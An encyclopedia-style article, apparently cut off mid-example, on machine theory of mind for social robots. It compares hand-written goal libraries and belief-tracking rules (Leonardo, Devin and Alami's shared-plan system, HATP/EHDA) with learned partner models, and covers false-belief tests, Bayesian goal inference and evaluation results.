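# Machine theory of mind for social robots: hand-written goal libraries versus learned models of a partner's intentions

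## What a robot has to work out about its partner

Machine theory of mind is a field of artificial intelligence and robotics that studies how a machine can estimate what a person wants and believes, and use that estimate to predict what the person will do. It matters most for social robots, which work among people. A social robot's partner is the person it works with or assists.

Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a kitchen table so that one of them can sweep off the crumbs. Two cups remain when the phone rings and the person goes into the hall to answer it. The robot puts the cups in a cupboard, shuts the door, sweeps the table and leaves the brush on a chair. Then the person comes back and reaches for the brush.

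A helpful response depends on what the person wants and what she knows, neither of which a camera records. She may want to sweep the table, put the brush away, or clean up some sugar she spilled in the hall. She left before the sweeping, a few crumbs hardly show from the doorway, and the cups are out of sight. If she thinks the table still needs sweeping, the robot can save her the trouble by telling her it is clean. If she can already see that, she wants the brush for something else, and being told is a minor nuisance.

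A robot cannot work out what its partner wants without some view of what the partner knows. Devin, Milliez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* that when a person is wrong about the world, their actions may fit their intention only in the world as they picture it.

### Goals, intentions and beliefs

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who used it for the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and inferring them yields predictions about behaviour. Researchers have not settled which mental states the term covers. Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, tabulated five different lists from the literature, some of which include bodily feelings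 and long-term dispositions. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, still found no rigorous definition of the machine version and proposed one. A robot that shares chores with a partner mostly needs to infer the partner's goals, beliefs and knowledge.

A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, such as a clean table. An intention is the plan of action they have chosen to reach it, such as clearing the table and then sweeping it with the brush. Devin and colleagues take these definitions from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Bianco and Ognibene use the terms differently. In their example, someone running down a mountain has the immediate goal of being somewhere else, but their underlying intention might be to escape an avalanche. A robot could recognise that the person is running without recognising that intention.

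A belief is whatever a person takes to be true, which may be false. The partner's awareness is what she knows about the world, the plan and the actions already done. A belief divergence occurs when the robot's estimate of her belief differs from what the robot holds to be true. For example, if the table is swept while she is out of the room, there is probably a belief divergence about the table when she walks back in.

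The standard test of whether a child can attribute a false belief is a puppet scene. In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted it from an earlier scene by Wimmer and Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. A child who answers "the box" is giving the marble's actual location. By about four, according to Leslie (1994), children predict Sally's behaviour from her false belief and answer "the basket".

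In the kitchen, the person is in Sally's position and the robot is in Anne's. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) points out that the test makes the child an uninvolved observer. The robot's position is easier than the child's in one respect, because the robot made the change itself and can tell the person about it.

Working out what Sally thinks about the marble is first-order attribution. Second-order attribution is working out what one person thinks about another's belief. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* gives an example in which Ayla moves some chocolate from a drawer to a toy box, and Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. The child is asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the right answer is the drawer. A child who says "the toy box" may be answering a simpler question, either where Murat will really look (one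 level down) or where the chocolate is (two levels down). *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech* gives seven as the typical age for passing second-order tasks.

A robot may also need to track second-order beliefs, such as what its partner thinks the robot believes. Suppose the person moves the brush from the chair to a drawer while the robot's head is turned away, but the robot sees the move through a ceiling camera. She now thinks the robot believes the brush is still on the chair. A robot that represents this can predict that she will tell it where the brush is, and it need not treat her remark as a sign that the brush has moved again.

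### The working parts

Most systems in this field combine a few techniques. Several start with situation assessment, which turns sensor data into symbolic facts. Devin and colleagues give examples such as "Bob is in the kitchen" and "Bob can reach the mug". Their software keeps one set of facts for the robot and a separate set for each person, and it updates each person's set by estimating what that person can perceive.

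Engineers describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and its effects, the facts that hold after it. Sweeping a table, for example, requires an empty table and a brush in hand, and its effect is a clean table. A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal. If the goal is a clean table and two cups are in the way, the planner finds that someone must move both cups before anyone sweeps. A plan that assigns steps to both the robot and its partner is a shared plan.

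A hierarchical task network adds recipes for breaking tasks into smaller ones. "Tidy the table" breaks down into "clear the table" and "sweep the table", and clearing breaks down into picking up and putting away each object. The planner chooses among the recipes and fills in the details, which is much faster than trying every legal sequence of actions. Engineers write the recipes before the robot runs, so the network can also serve as a goal library, a fixed list of goals with the steps that reach them. The robot can then use the network to infer a partner's goal from an action. For example, carrying a cup to the cupboard is a step in "clear the table", and perhaps in no other goal on the list.

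That reverse use is a simple case of goal inference, which means estimating a person's goal from her actions or words. Often an action fits several goals, and Bayes' rule says how far it should shift the estimate towards each:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

Here P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the action, P(action | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way, and P(action) is the sum of P(action | goal) × P(goal) over all the candidate goals. Suppose the robot considers only two goals, finishing the table, with probability 0.6, and making tea, with probability 0.4. Someone who wants to finish the table picks up the brush with probability 0.5, and someone who wants tea does so with probability 0.05. When the person picks up the brush, the probability that she means to finish the table rises from 0.6 to 0.30 ÷ 0.32, or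 about 0.94.

But the figure of 0.5 was based on the assumption that she thinks the table is unswept. If she knows it is clean, she has little more use for a brush if her goal is the table than if it is tea. With 0.05 for both goals, the answer returns to its starting value of 0.6, so the brush gives the robot no evidence about which goal she has. And if she wants the brush for the sugar in the hall, a goal that is not on the list, the formula still divides all the probability between the table and the tea.

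Goal inference of this kind can also be slow. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes many existing methods as passive, since they deduce intent only after the person has acted. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, lets the robot weigh the value of finding out. It consists of possible states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, probabilities for what the sensors will register, and rewards. The robot cannot see the full state, so it keeps a probability for each one, updates these by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time. At the table the hidden part of the state would be the person's goal and whether she has noticed the clean surface. Asking "Do you need the brush?" moves no crumbs, yet a POMDP can favour the question because the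 answer improves the choices that follow. (Roboticists call this set of probabilities a "belief" as well. It measures the robot's uncertainty and has nothing to do with what the person believes.)

A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network fitted to recorded demonstrations or improved by trial and error. Such a network might respond to the table and the person's outstretched hand with the arm motion that passes her the brush, without any explicit entry for her goal. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of learned policy, vision-language-action models, which translate camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. A learned partner model uses the same methods to predict what the person will do or want.

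A large language model can replace one part of a system and leave the rest unchanged. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build a structure that each sees from a different side. For each goal the person might have, the language model generates plausible actions and compares them with what the person has done. The result replaces P(action | goal) in Bayes' rule. In the kitchen table example, an engineer would no longer have to set the 0.5 and the 0.05 by hand, but someone or something would still have to supply the list of goals.

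### From Cog to Leonardo

Roboticists took the idea of theory of mind from child psychology. According to Jung, *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* (Scassellati, 2002) is generally regarded as the first systematic attempt to import the developmental models. Scassellati used two accounts of how children acquire the ability, Leslie's and Baron-Cohen's, as guides for building a robot. Baron-Cohen's account has four modules: one interprets self-propelled motion as goal-directed, one detects where eyes are pointing, one registers that two people are attending to the same thing, and one represents beliefs.

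The robot was Cog, a humanoid torso at MIT, and it achieved only the beginnings of this. In the version of the paper Scassellati presented at a 2000 conference, Cog could find faces and extract images of eyes. A program to tell animate from inanimate motion was still unfinished, and Cog could not attribute beliefs to anyone.

Leonardo, a later MIT robot, did attribute beliefs to people. *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes how it ran two copies of its own belief software. The first copy received all the sensor data. For the second, the robot recalculated the same data relative to the person's position and removed anything outside her cone of vision or behind an obstacle. If someone swapped two objects while she was away, the second copy kept their old positions. To infer her goal, Leonardo matched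 her movement to one of its own action schemas, which link preconditions and an action to an expected outcome. It then moved up the hierarchy of schemas until the next step was ambiguous. Psychologists call the underlying idea simulation theory, which holds that people predict what others will do by asking what they themselves would do with the other person's beliefs and desires.

The test was based on the Sally-Anne task. An actor watched cookies go into one box and chips into another, then left the room while the experimenter swapped them. The actor returned and tried to open the box that had held the cookies. A good helper should provide cookies, even though that box now held chips. Of 20 human participants, 14 handed over the right food and 3 the wrong one. Leonardo, which could open its own boxes by remote control, revealed the right food in this task and in all the variants.

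Breazeal and colleagues had expected people to do better than the robot. However, the test conditions favoured the robot. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the people and objects to the millimetre, there were two foods to choose between, and the schemas already covered opening boxes to get food. The task therefore depended mostly on memory, and several participants reported trouble remembering what was where. The system also settled on a single goal, and Breazeal and colleagues noted that more complex surroundings would require several hypotheses, each with a probability.

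Later work widened what a robot could track. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton had a robot respond to a teammate's unexpected action by simulating several hypothetical models of that teammate and picking the most likely cause. Sandra Devin and Rachid Alami extended the tracking from objects to the shared plan. By 2018 the journal *Science Robotics* had listed theory of mind among the field's grand challenges.

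Jung now argues that the whole approach will reach a plateau. In Jung's view, people usually act, see how the other person responds, and adjust, rather than decoding each other's hidden states first. Robots should therefore learn policies for keeping an interaction going and repairing it when it goes wrong. This suits a narrow doorway or a handover, where a wrong guess shows at once and does little harm. It suits the cups in the cupboard less well, because the person may show no sign of her ignorance until she needs a cup, and by then the robot may be in another room.

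### Where the approaches part

Breazeal and colleagues recall two complaints that Pollack made in 1990 about programs that recognise plans. The programs assume that the observer and the person acting share one library of recipes. They also treat a plan as only a recipe and ignore the beliefs behind it, so they cannot recognise a plan that rests on a mistaken belief. Both complaints still apply, and they lead to the two questions that divide the field.

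Engineers can write a library of candidate goals, a program can learn them from data, or a language model can propose them during the interaction. Some work skips this step, as when Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) plan for a team whose shared objective the robot already knows. The source of the goals affects generality, meaning how many tasks, goals and partners a method covers before someone has to rebuild it. Bianco and Ognibene (2019) objected that prewired knowledge adapts badly to new settings, but also that neural networks would need prohibitively large datasets and retraining for each new task. The second objection is now more dated than the first, because a language model brings general knowledge of households that nobody collected for the robot. Whether its proposals suit a particular person at a particular table is a question of robustness, meaning how well a method works when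 its assumptions fail.

A robot has to work out what its partner is aware of. Leonardo used a hand-written rule that people know what has been in their line of sight. If a person takes a phone call in the hall while the robot sweeps the table clean, the rule correctly predicts that she doesn't know the table is done, as long as she didn't hear the sweeping. The rule does worse once she is back, since she can look straight at the clean table and not notice it because she is still thinking about the call. The problem remains open in ordinary homes, where Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate a teammate's beliefs about a household from what the robot itself has observed, in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*. A learned policy may contain no separate record of what the partner is aware of. It might still tell her at the right moment that the table is done,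 but if it kept quiet, an engineer who wanted to know why would have no list of her beliefs to check.

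## Tracking a partner's knowledge with hand-written goals and rules

Leonardo's record of a person's beliefs covered where objects were. Someone who returns to a half-finished chore also needs to know which steps are done and which of the remaining ones are hers. *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) extended the robot's record to the shared plan and used it to decide when the robot should speak. Engineers supply the goals, the actions and the rules for who notices what, and no part of the system learns from data, which makes it a good reference case for the hand-written approach. The paper won a best paper award at the 2016 Human-Robot Interaction conference, according to LAAS-CNRS, the Toulouse laboratory where Devin and Alami built the system.

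Devin and Alami wanted a robot that would say enough to keep its partner from guessing, without tiring her by reporting every detail of a plan. Earlier robots used estimates of what a person saw to interpret speech or recognise actions. Theirs would also use these estimates during a joint task, and would tell its partner what she had missed only if not knowing it could disrupt the work.

### Goals, actions and plans as sets of facts

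Devin (2017), in *Decisional issues during Human-Robot Joint Action*, her doctoral thesis, sets out the definitions in full. Everything rests on facts with three parts, such as ⟨book, isOn, table⟩. The robot's world state is the set of facts it holds to be true. The larger units are then:

- goal = ⟨name, actors, parameters, objective⟩
- action = ⟨identifier, name, actors, parameters, preconditions, effects⟩
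- shared plan = ⟨identifier, actions, links⟩

A goal's objective is a set of facts that must be true at the end. If the robot and Bob are clearing the kitchen table, the objective is that nothing is on it. Preconditions and effects are also sets of facts. Each link in a plan joins two actions, the first of which must succeed before the second can begin.

For each person H, the robot also keeps an estimated mental state:

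MS(H) = ⟨g_H, g_R(H), SP(H), WS(H)⟩

Here g_H is the robot's estimate of her goal, and g_R(H) is the goal she thinks the robot is pursuing. SP(H) is the shared plan as she knows it, and WS(H) is the world as she knows it.

The robot infers very little for the two goal entries and does most of its inference for the other two. A person chooses the goal, through dialogue or a typed command, from a library that the engineers wrote. When the robot starts on a goal, it enters that goal for everyone listed as an actor, and it assumes that anyone who can see the robot knows its goal. Devin describes the module that handles goals as basic and suggests that a program for recognising intentions could later provide its input.

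The steps come from a symbolic planner, the Human-Aware Task Planner (HATP), which uses a hierarchical task network. It produces one stream of actions for the robot and one for the person, with synchronisation points where one must wait for the other (Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues, 2017, *Artificial cognition for social human–robot interaction*). Engineers assign a cost to each action and can add "social rules", for instance to avoid plans that leave the person idle or make her depend on the robot at every step. The person's stream is also the robot's prediction of what she will do.

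### How the robot estimates what she has noticed

The LAAS architecture starts with situation assessment. Lemaignan and colleagues describe a program called SPARK that keeps a three-dimensional model of the room, built from computer models of the objects and furniture and a tracked skeleton for each person. SPARK determines what a person can see by placing a virtual camera at her eyes and checking which objects are in view and unobstructed. It uses a narrower cone of view to determine what she is looking at. To determine what she can reach, it calculates how her arm could move and checks for collisions. SPARK repeats this process about ten times a second and sends any changes to a central store of facts.

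The robot keeps a separate store for each person, so it can record without contradiction that a book is visible to itself and hidden from its partner. Devin's system uses a similar program, TOASTER, and adds the state of the plan to each person's store.

Geometry only helps with facts that someone could see. Engineers have to declare other facts, such as whether an opaque bottle is full, non-observable. In Devin's rules, a person learns a non-observable fact by performing the action that causes it, by watching someone else perform that action, or by hearing it from another agent.

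Devin and Alami then give every action in the plan a label in the partner's estimated mental state:

| Label | What the robot estimates about the partner |
|---|---|
| PLANNED | She knows the action comes later |
| NEEDED | She knows its turn has come in the plan |
| READY | She knows its turn has come and that it is possible now |
| PROGRESS | She knows someone is doing it |
| DONE | She takes it to have succeeded |
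| FAILED | She knows it failed |
| ASKED | The robot has asked her to do it |
| UNKNOWN | She does not know of the action |

The thesis sorts the same information into lists of previous, current, next and later actions, and gives the rules for moving an action between them. All actions in a new plan start in the list of later actions. An action becomes READY for the partner when she believes that its preconditions hold and that every action linked before it has succeeded. Because this depends on her estimated beliefs, an action can be READY for the robot and still PLANNED for her.

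The simplest way for her to learn that an action is under way is to see the person or robot doing it. If she can also see them when the action ends, or if she performed it herself, the robot records that she knows whether it succeeded. Two further rules assume that she can infer that an action is done. If she knew that an action was under way or due, and her version of the world now includes all its effects, the robot infers that she believes it is DONE. It infers the same if she knew the action was under way and can now see that the actor has stopped.

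The last of these rules can lead the robot to attribute a false belief to its partner. Suppose the robot starts to put a book on a shelf, the partner looks away, and the book falls behind the shelf. When she looks back, the robot is no longer holding the book and seems to have finished. The robot then records the action as FAILED for itself and DONE for her, which is a belief divergence about the plan.

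### When the robot speaks

Devin's robot does not mention every difference between what it knows and what its partner knows. This follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people acting together need to agree only on the parts of their plans that mesh. If the robot has put a book away and nothing the partner has to do depends on it, the robot need not tell the partner.

The most important rule applies when the partner's next action is READY in the robot's own knowledge but not in its estimate of hers. The robot follows the links back from that action and, if she does not know that an earlier step is done, tells her. It then checks the action's preconditions and tells her about any she does not know. It checks earlier steps first because telling her about one can also give her the missing facts.

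The robot also uses the same comparison in reverse to prevent mistakes. If it estimates that its partner thinks an action is READY when the action is not, it looks for the false belief responsible, either about an earlier step or about the world, and corrects it. For example, if the partner thinks the fallen book is still on its shelf, the robot would tell her that it fell if her next step depended on the book.

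The robot also announces its own actions if the partner does not expect them. If a goal has been achieved or has become impossible and she does not know, the robot tells her as soon as she is available.

A separate rule covers a partner who should act but does nothing. If she is busy or has left the task, the robot waits. It does not try to work out what she is busy with or whether that serves some other goal. If she seems free, the robot first assumes that its estimate was wrong and she does not know it is her turn, so it asks her to do the step. If she still does nothing, it treats the action as failed and looks for a plan without it.

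This is the main place where the system represents uncertainty about its own estimates. The facts in the partner's store carry no probabilities. The store records only whether she knows that the table is swept, and the robot detects an error only when she fails to act on a fact recorded there.

### The table example

In Devin's worked example, a person and a PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, have to clear three books off a table, sweep it and put the books back. Only the robot can reach the grey book, only the person can reach the blue one, and both can reach the white one. Only the robot can sweep.

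In the first plan, the partner is supposed to move the white book. She moves the blue book and leaves while the robot is still moving the grey one. The robot finishes, waits for a set time, and then makes a new plan in which it moves the white book itself. It moves the book and sweeps the table, and then the partner comes back. The table below follows the main steps of the new plan, using the labels from the 2016 paper.

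| Step | Robot's own record on her return | Estimate for her while away | Estimate for her on return | Estimate for her after the robot speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot removes grey book | DONE | PROGRESS | DONE | DONE |
| Partner removes blue book | DONE | DONE | DONE | DONE |
| Robot removes white book | DONE | READY | DONE | DONE |
| Robot sweeps table | DONE | PLANNED | READY | DONE |
| Partner puts blue book back | READY | PLANNED | PLANNED | READY |

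When she returns, she can see the grey and white books on the robot's shelf, so the robot infers that she knows both moves are done. But the engineers declared the effect of sweeping non-observable, and she did not see the robot sweep, so the robot infers that she thinks the table still needs sweeping and it is too early to put her book back. The robot finds that her last step is READY according to its own knowledge but not according to its estimate of hers. It follows the link from that step back to the sweeping and tells her that the table is swept, without mentioning the two books. She puts the blue book back, and the robot returns the others.

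In the table, while the partner is out of the room, her record includes the robot's removal of the white book, although the robot made that plan after she left. Devin assumes that the partner's plan is always the same as the robot's and that only the labels differ. This assumption does no harm here, since the missing book is plain to see. If the new plan had given her a different job, the robot might have wrongly recorded that she knew about it. It would then have said nothing until her inaction prompted it to ask.

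The declaration about sweeping matters just as much. Suppose the same system were in the kitchen where the person left to answer the phone, with a clean table as the shared goal. If an engineer had declared cleanliness non-observable, the robot would tell her when she returned that the table was clean. If the engineer had declared it observable, the robot would say nothing once she could see the table, even if she didn't notice that the crumbs were gone. The robot wouldn't mention the cups in the cupboard in either case, because none of her remaining steps depends on them.

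### What the evaluations measured

Devin and Alami tested the system in simulation on two tasks, the table task and an inventory. In the inventory, the person and the robot each had coloured objects that the robot had to scan before someone dropped them into the box of the same colour. The simulated person carried out the steps assigned to her, but left and came back at random moments. Devin and Alami counted the facts the robot told her and compared their system with two simpler ones.

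| When the robot speaks | Mean facts told, table | Mean facts told, inventory |
|---|---|---|
| When a divergence affects the joint work | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| After every action the partner missed | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| After every action the robot performs | 4.44 | 10.0 |

On the table task, the system told the person less than half as much as a robot that reported everything she had missed. The reduction was larger on the inventory task because the robot says nothing about the objects it will store itself. Scanning an object and dropping it into a box both have non-observable effects, so a person who was away cannot tell that they have happened, but she needs to know about a scan only if she has to store that object.

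The thesis reports lower figures for the table, 0.94, 2.14 and 3.72 over 100 runs, in the same order. The system's 0.94 has a standard deviation of 0.24, as one would expect if the robot told the person one fact, presumably the sweeping, in 94 of the runs and nothing in the other six.

These figures show that the rules filter speech as intended, but not that the filter is right about people, because the simulated person has no mind for the robot to misjudge and does her part of the plan when she is there. Counting facts also doesn't distinguish useful silence from harmful silence, since a robot that never spoke would score zero.

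A later set of simulations in the thesis helps with the second problem. Devin used a harder version of the inventory, in which the person had to leave the room to fetch and store her cubes, and compared the new system with an older one that didn't estimate its partner's mental state. One version of the older system announced everything and averaged 20.7 to 25.2 remarks per run, depending on the simulated person's character. Another spoke only when strictly necessary and was the slowest of all, partly because the simulated person stood waiting to store cubes that the robot had already scanned while she was away. The new system made 1.6 to 3.4 remarks and avoided those waits. However, it also had a new way of deciding during the task who should do which step, so the improvement can't all be attributed to tracking her knowledge.

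Devin then ran the task with a real PR2 and 21 people who had no significant experience of robotics. In pilot runs, some people made sure they missed nothing by staying in front of the robot while it scanned and hurrying through places where they could not see it. The experimenter therefore called each participant away partway through the task to build a Lego shape, so that everyone would miss something. The pilot runs are a small piece of evidence that some people will keep track of what the robot is doing themselves, which is work the robot's rules are meant to save them.

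Participants rated the new system above the old one overall (p ≈ 0.001), but the difference was not significant on the questions most relevant to the speaking rules, which covered what the robot said and when (p ≈ 0.31). Some participants found the talkative version comforting because it spared them from making decisions or interpreting the robot's movements, though they expected it to become annoying with use. Devin doubted that one session could settle the matter, since "the users are basically happy to 'play' with the robot". *Evaluating the Pertinence of Robot Decisions in a Human-Robot Joint Action Context* presents its questionnaire as a tool for other researchers, on the grounds that existing ones mostly dealt with narrower behaviours.

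After each session, Devin also asked participants short yes-or-no questions, such as whether they thought all the cubes had been scanned, to refresh their memories before the main questionnaire. Asking similar questions during the task and comparing the answers with the robot's record of participants' beliefs would have directly tested whether the robot's estimates were right.

### What the system takes for granted

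The assumptions behind the rules are explicit, so it is fairly easy to see where they would fail. The first is that the partner is committed to a goal she and the robot have already agreed on, and will not give it up unless she learns that it is impossible. If she does something outside the plan, the robot waits for her to finish and then finds a new plan for the same goal. It does not consider that she may now want something else. Görür and colleagues later criticised the approach on related grounds.

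The system also assumes that a partner who is present and looking at the robot will see and understand what it does, and that a partner who is present will hear and understand what it says. Situation assessment can establish that the robot is within the partner's field of view, but the system relies on a rule written by an engineer to conclude that she knows the robot has swept the table. Like Leonardo's line-of-sight rule, this rule can be wrong because she may look without noticing.

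The two possible errors have different consequences. If the robot wrongly concludes that she missed an action, it may tell her something she already knows. If it wrongly concludes that she saw the action, it doesn't tell her about it. The robot eventually detects this second error through the rule about inaction, after some waiting, if she has a step to perform, but otherwise no rule leads the robot to discover it.

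The system is also limited to first-order attribution. Devin cites research which found that orders above the second do not help in cooperative tasks, but that is a reason to stop at the second order, not the first. If the partner tells the robot where the brush is because she thinks it did not see her move the brush, the system cannot represent her reason.

Finally, the robot's own perception has to be very good, because any error in it enters the partner's record as a fact. Lemaignan and colleagues say that situation assessment relied on nearly perfect perception and on objects known in advance, each with a printed tag. Their experiments typically involved about ten objects and two agents, and they did not claim that their methods for connecting words and symbols to things would work in general. Devin's system recognised human actions mainly from distances between people and objects.

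### The case for writing it by hand

The best argument for this approach is that people can check it. If the robot fails to tell someone that the table is swept, an engineer can check the record to see whether it listed the sweeping as DONE for that person, which rule put it there, and whether the cause was a mistaken line of sight or a bad declaration about what is observable. The engineer can then correct the fault where it occurred and predict what the correction will do. Lemaignan and colleagues deliberately kept the robot's knowledge in one central store because this makes the flow of information easy to observe and lets engineers replace one module without rebuilding the rest.

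They used concepts close to those people use, such as "book", "on" and "give", because they assumed that a robot could interact at a human level more easily if it used human-level meanings internally. This helped in one demonstration, where a man carrying a box asked the robot for "the video tape". The robot could see two tapes, one on the table and one inside a cardboard box, but the man could see only the one on the table. A rule in the robot's language program treats "the" as a sign that the speaker means an object he already knows about, so the robot checked its record of what he could see and identified the right tape without asking. A record of what a partner has missed can also help a robot understand what the partner says and plan steps the partner can carry out.

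This system needed no demonstrations or training. Its rules for tracking and speaking do not mention books, cubes or boxes, so Devin and Alami could use them for both the table and the inventory tasks. For a new task, engineers only have to describe the actions, the recipes and the facts that people cannot see. The system can also work with a partner it has never met, unlike a method that needs to watch her first. These advantages make a strong case for hand-written rules in a hospital or factory, where the tasks are few and someone has to answer for what the robot does.

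The plan also records which steps depend on which, so the robot can work out which missing fact is keeping the partner from continuing, and tell her that. A robot that only noticed she had been away would have to tell her everything or guess what she needed to know.

Izquierdo-Badiola, Rizzo and Alenyà extended this approach in *Planning Interactions as an Event Handling Solution* by tracking the partner's capacity and motivation as well as her knowledge. If she lacks any of the three, the planner gives her actions a higher penalty. If the robot had no way to interact with her, the planner would respond to a distracted partner by giving all her work to the robot, much as Devin's robot takes over the white book. The robot can therefore motivate her, help her or share knowledge with her first, which keeps the work more evenly divided. Izquierdo-Badiola and colleagues showed this in three simulated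 cases, assuming that the interaction always succeeds.

The drawback is how much someone has to write and maintain. Lemaignan and colleagues found that a store of about 100 classes and 200 individual items took around a tenth of a second to process each time, and that adding a seemingly simple statement could slow it down noticeably. The descriptions of actions were in a different format from the rest of the knowledge, so the robot had two bodies of knowledge to maintain. Every new chore adds to both and requires more judgements about what a person can be expected to notice. Alami has since worked on combining the approach with language models, and LAAS-CNRS lists a 2026 paper by Gargioni, Alami and Fogli on a hybrid architecture for robot coaching.

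The 2016 system deals with false beliefs only as they arise during the task, a limit that better descriptions would not remove. The robot sweeps while its partner is away because sweeping is the next step in the plan, and it considers what she knows only when she returns. The robot could foresee the problem before sweeping only if the planner itself reasoned about what she will not know.

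## Planning ahead for what a partner will not know

Many absences are predictable, though one caused by an unexpected phone call is not. Someone who is cooking pasta and keeps the packet in another room will have to leave the kitchen to get it. Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, argue that a robot can foresee such an absence if it reasons about beliefs while planning. It can then tell its partner what she missed before her not knowing causes a problem, or postpone a task until she is there to see it.

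### Two task networks and a branching plan

HATP, the planner Devin used, writes one plan for two agents and assumes that the person will carry out her part. *HATP/EHDA* (Buisan, Favier and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. Its planner, whose added letters stand for "Emulation of Human Decisions and Actions", has two hierarchical task networks, one for the robot and one for the person. It decides what the robot does but treats the person as uncontrollable, so it can only predict what she might do and try to influence it.

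The robot and the person each have their own task agenda, beliefs and possible actions, and the planner alternates between the two. On the robot's turn, the planner works out which actions could come next. On the person's turn, it does the same from her agenda and estimated beliefs, and keeps every action she might choose. The plan therefore branches, with a robot response to each of her choices. It has no branch for an action that is missing from her task network.

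The planner then picks the robot's actions from this tree. *A Model of Compliant and Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2025) describes how the planner assigns each complete branch a cost, which can include social costs and penalties for undesirable states. The planner works backwards from the ends of the branches, taking the lowest cost wherever the robot chooses and the average wherever the person chooses. For example, if the robot starts with the stove, the person's two possible replies lead to plans that cost 6 and 10. If it starts with the salt, they lead to plans that cost 2 and 12. The averages are 8 and 7, so the robot starts with the salt. A planner that guarded against the worst case would start with the stove, because the highest possible cost is then 10 instead of 12.

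When either agent acted, the first version of HATP/EHDA normally updated both agents' beliefs, as if both had seen the action. Engineers could work around this by writing special reactions into the task networks, but had to do so separately for each task.

### What she can see and what she has to be told

In *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022) gave the planner general rules for who learns what. Engineers divide the environment into places, such as a kitchen and the room next door, and link each relevant fact to a place. Two agents are co-present when they are in the same place.

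Engineers also mark each kind of fact as observable or inferable. Inferable facts, like Devin's non-observable facts, have no visible sign. Favier and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts sugar in a man's coffee and pushes the cup towards him while he isn't paying attention. When he looks back, he can see that the cup has moved but not that the coffee contains sugar.

The person's estimated beliefs can change in four ways:

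- She performs an action and learns its effects.
- She is co-present while the robot performs an action, and learns its effects, including the inferable ones.
- She assesses the situation around her and learns every observable fact linked to that place.
- The robot tells her a fact.

The 2023 paper writes the first three as two updates that the planner runs after every action. Let R(x) be the value of fact x in the robot's beliefs and H(x) its value in the person's estimated beliefs. If an action sets x to w, then:

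- H′(x) = w if she performs the action or is co-present with the robot just before or after it; otherwise H′(x) = H(x)
- new H(x) = new R(x) if x is observable and she is in the place linked to x; otherwise new H(x) = H′(x)

The planner applies these rules itself, so engineers only have to describe how an action changes the world, not what each person learns from it.

The planner uses places as a coarse substitute for the geometry in Devin's system, which checked what was in front of a person's eyes several times a second. A planner can't run those checks on events that haven't happened yet. Engineers therefore have to set the boundaries of each place so that anyone in it can see every observable fact there and follow what the others are doing. A large kitchen where the partner might stand with her back to the stove would break this rule. So would a distracted partner, because the planner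 has no noisy evidence about attention to weigh.

The rules also have trouble representing that a partner can notice something is missing. If a partner wrongly believes the pasta is in the kitchen, the model doesn't correct her belief when she is standing there, because it has no separate fact for "the pasta is not here". If the mistake matters, the planner has the robot tell her where the pasta is, even though a real person might already have noticed the empty shelf.

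### Which false beliefs the robot corrects

The planner does not correct most false beliefs. To find the ones that matter, it lists the actions the person might take next given her estimated beliefs, then lists those she might take if she believed what the robot believes. A false belief matters if the two lists differ, or if an action on both lists would have different effects under the two sets of beliefs.

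Several of her beliefs may be wrong at once, and correcting one or two may be enough. The planner creates a possible announcement for each false belief and runs a breadth-first search over them, trying one correction, then two, and so on, until no relevant divergence remains. It weights every announcement equally, so the first answer it finds uses the fewest facts. In the worst case, ten false beliefs would require checking 1,024 combinations, though the tests described below involved far fewer.

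Favier and colleagues call the relevance test "myopic". It considers the partner's next action but not how much harm a mistake would do, so the robot would speak as readily to prevent a harmless detour as to prevent a ruined dinner.

The 2023 version of their pasta task shows the rules at work. A pot of water is on the stove and the pasta is in the next room. Before the person pours in the pasta, the stove has to be on and the water has to be salted. The robot turns on the stove, the person fetches and pours the pasta, and either of them can add the salt. The robot also has to clean the counter, which is not part of the shared task. The state of the stove is observable, while the salt and the clean counter are inferable. The person may start with the salt or with the pasta, and the plan has three branches:

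| What the person does first | What the robot does while she is away | Her false beliefs when she returns | What the robot does about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds salt, then fetches the pasta | Cleans the counter | The counter is still dirty | Nothing |
| Fetches the pasta | Turns on the stove and adds salt | The water is unsalted | Tells her about the salt |
| Fetches the pasta | Turns on the stove and then waits | None | Adds salt while she watches |

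In the first branch, her remaining step doesn't depend on the counter, so the robot doesn't mention it. In the second, she can see that the stove is on, but she might salt the water again. The divergence is relevant because she would have gone straight to pouring the pasta if she had known about the salt.

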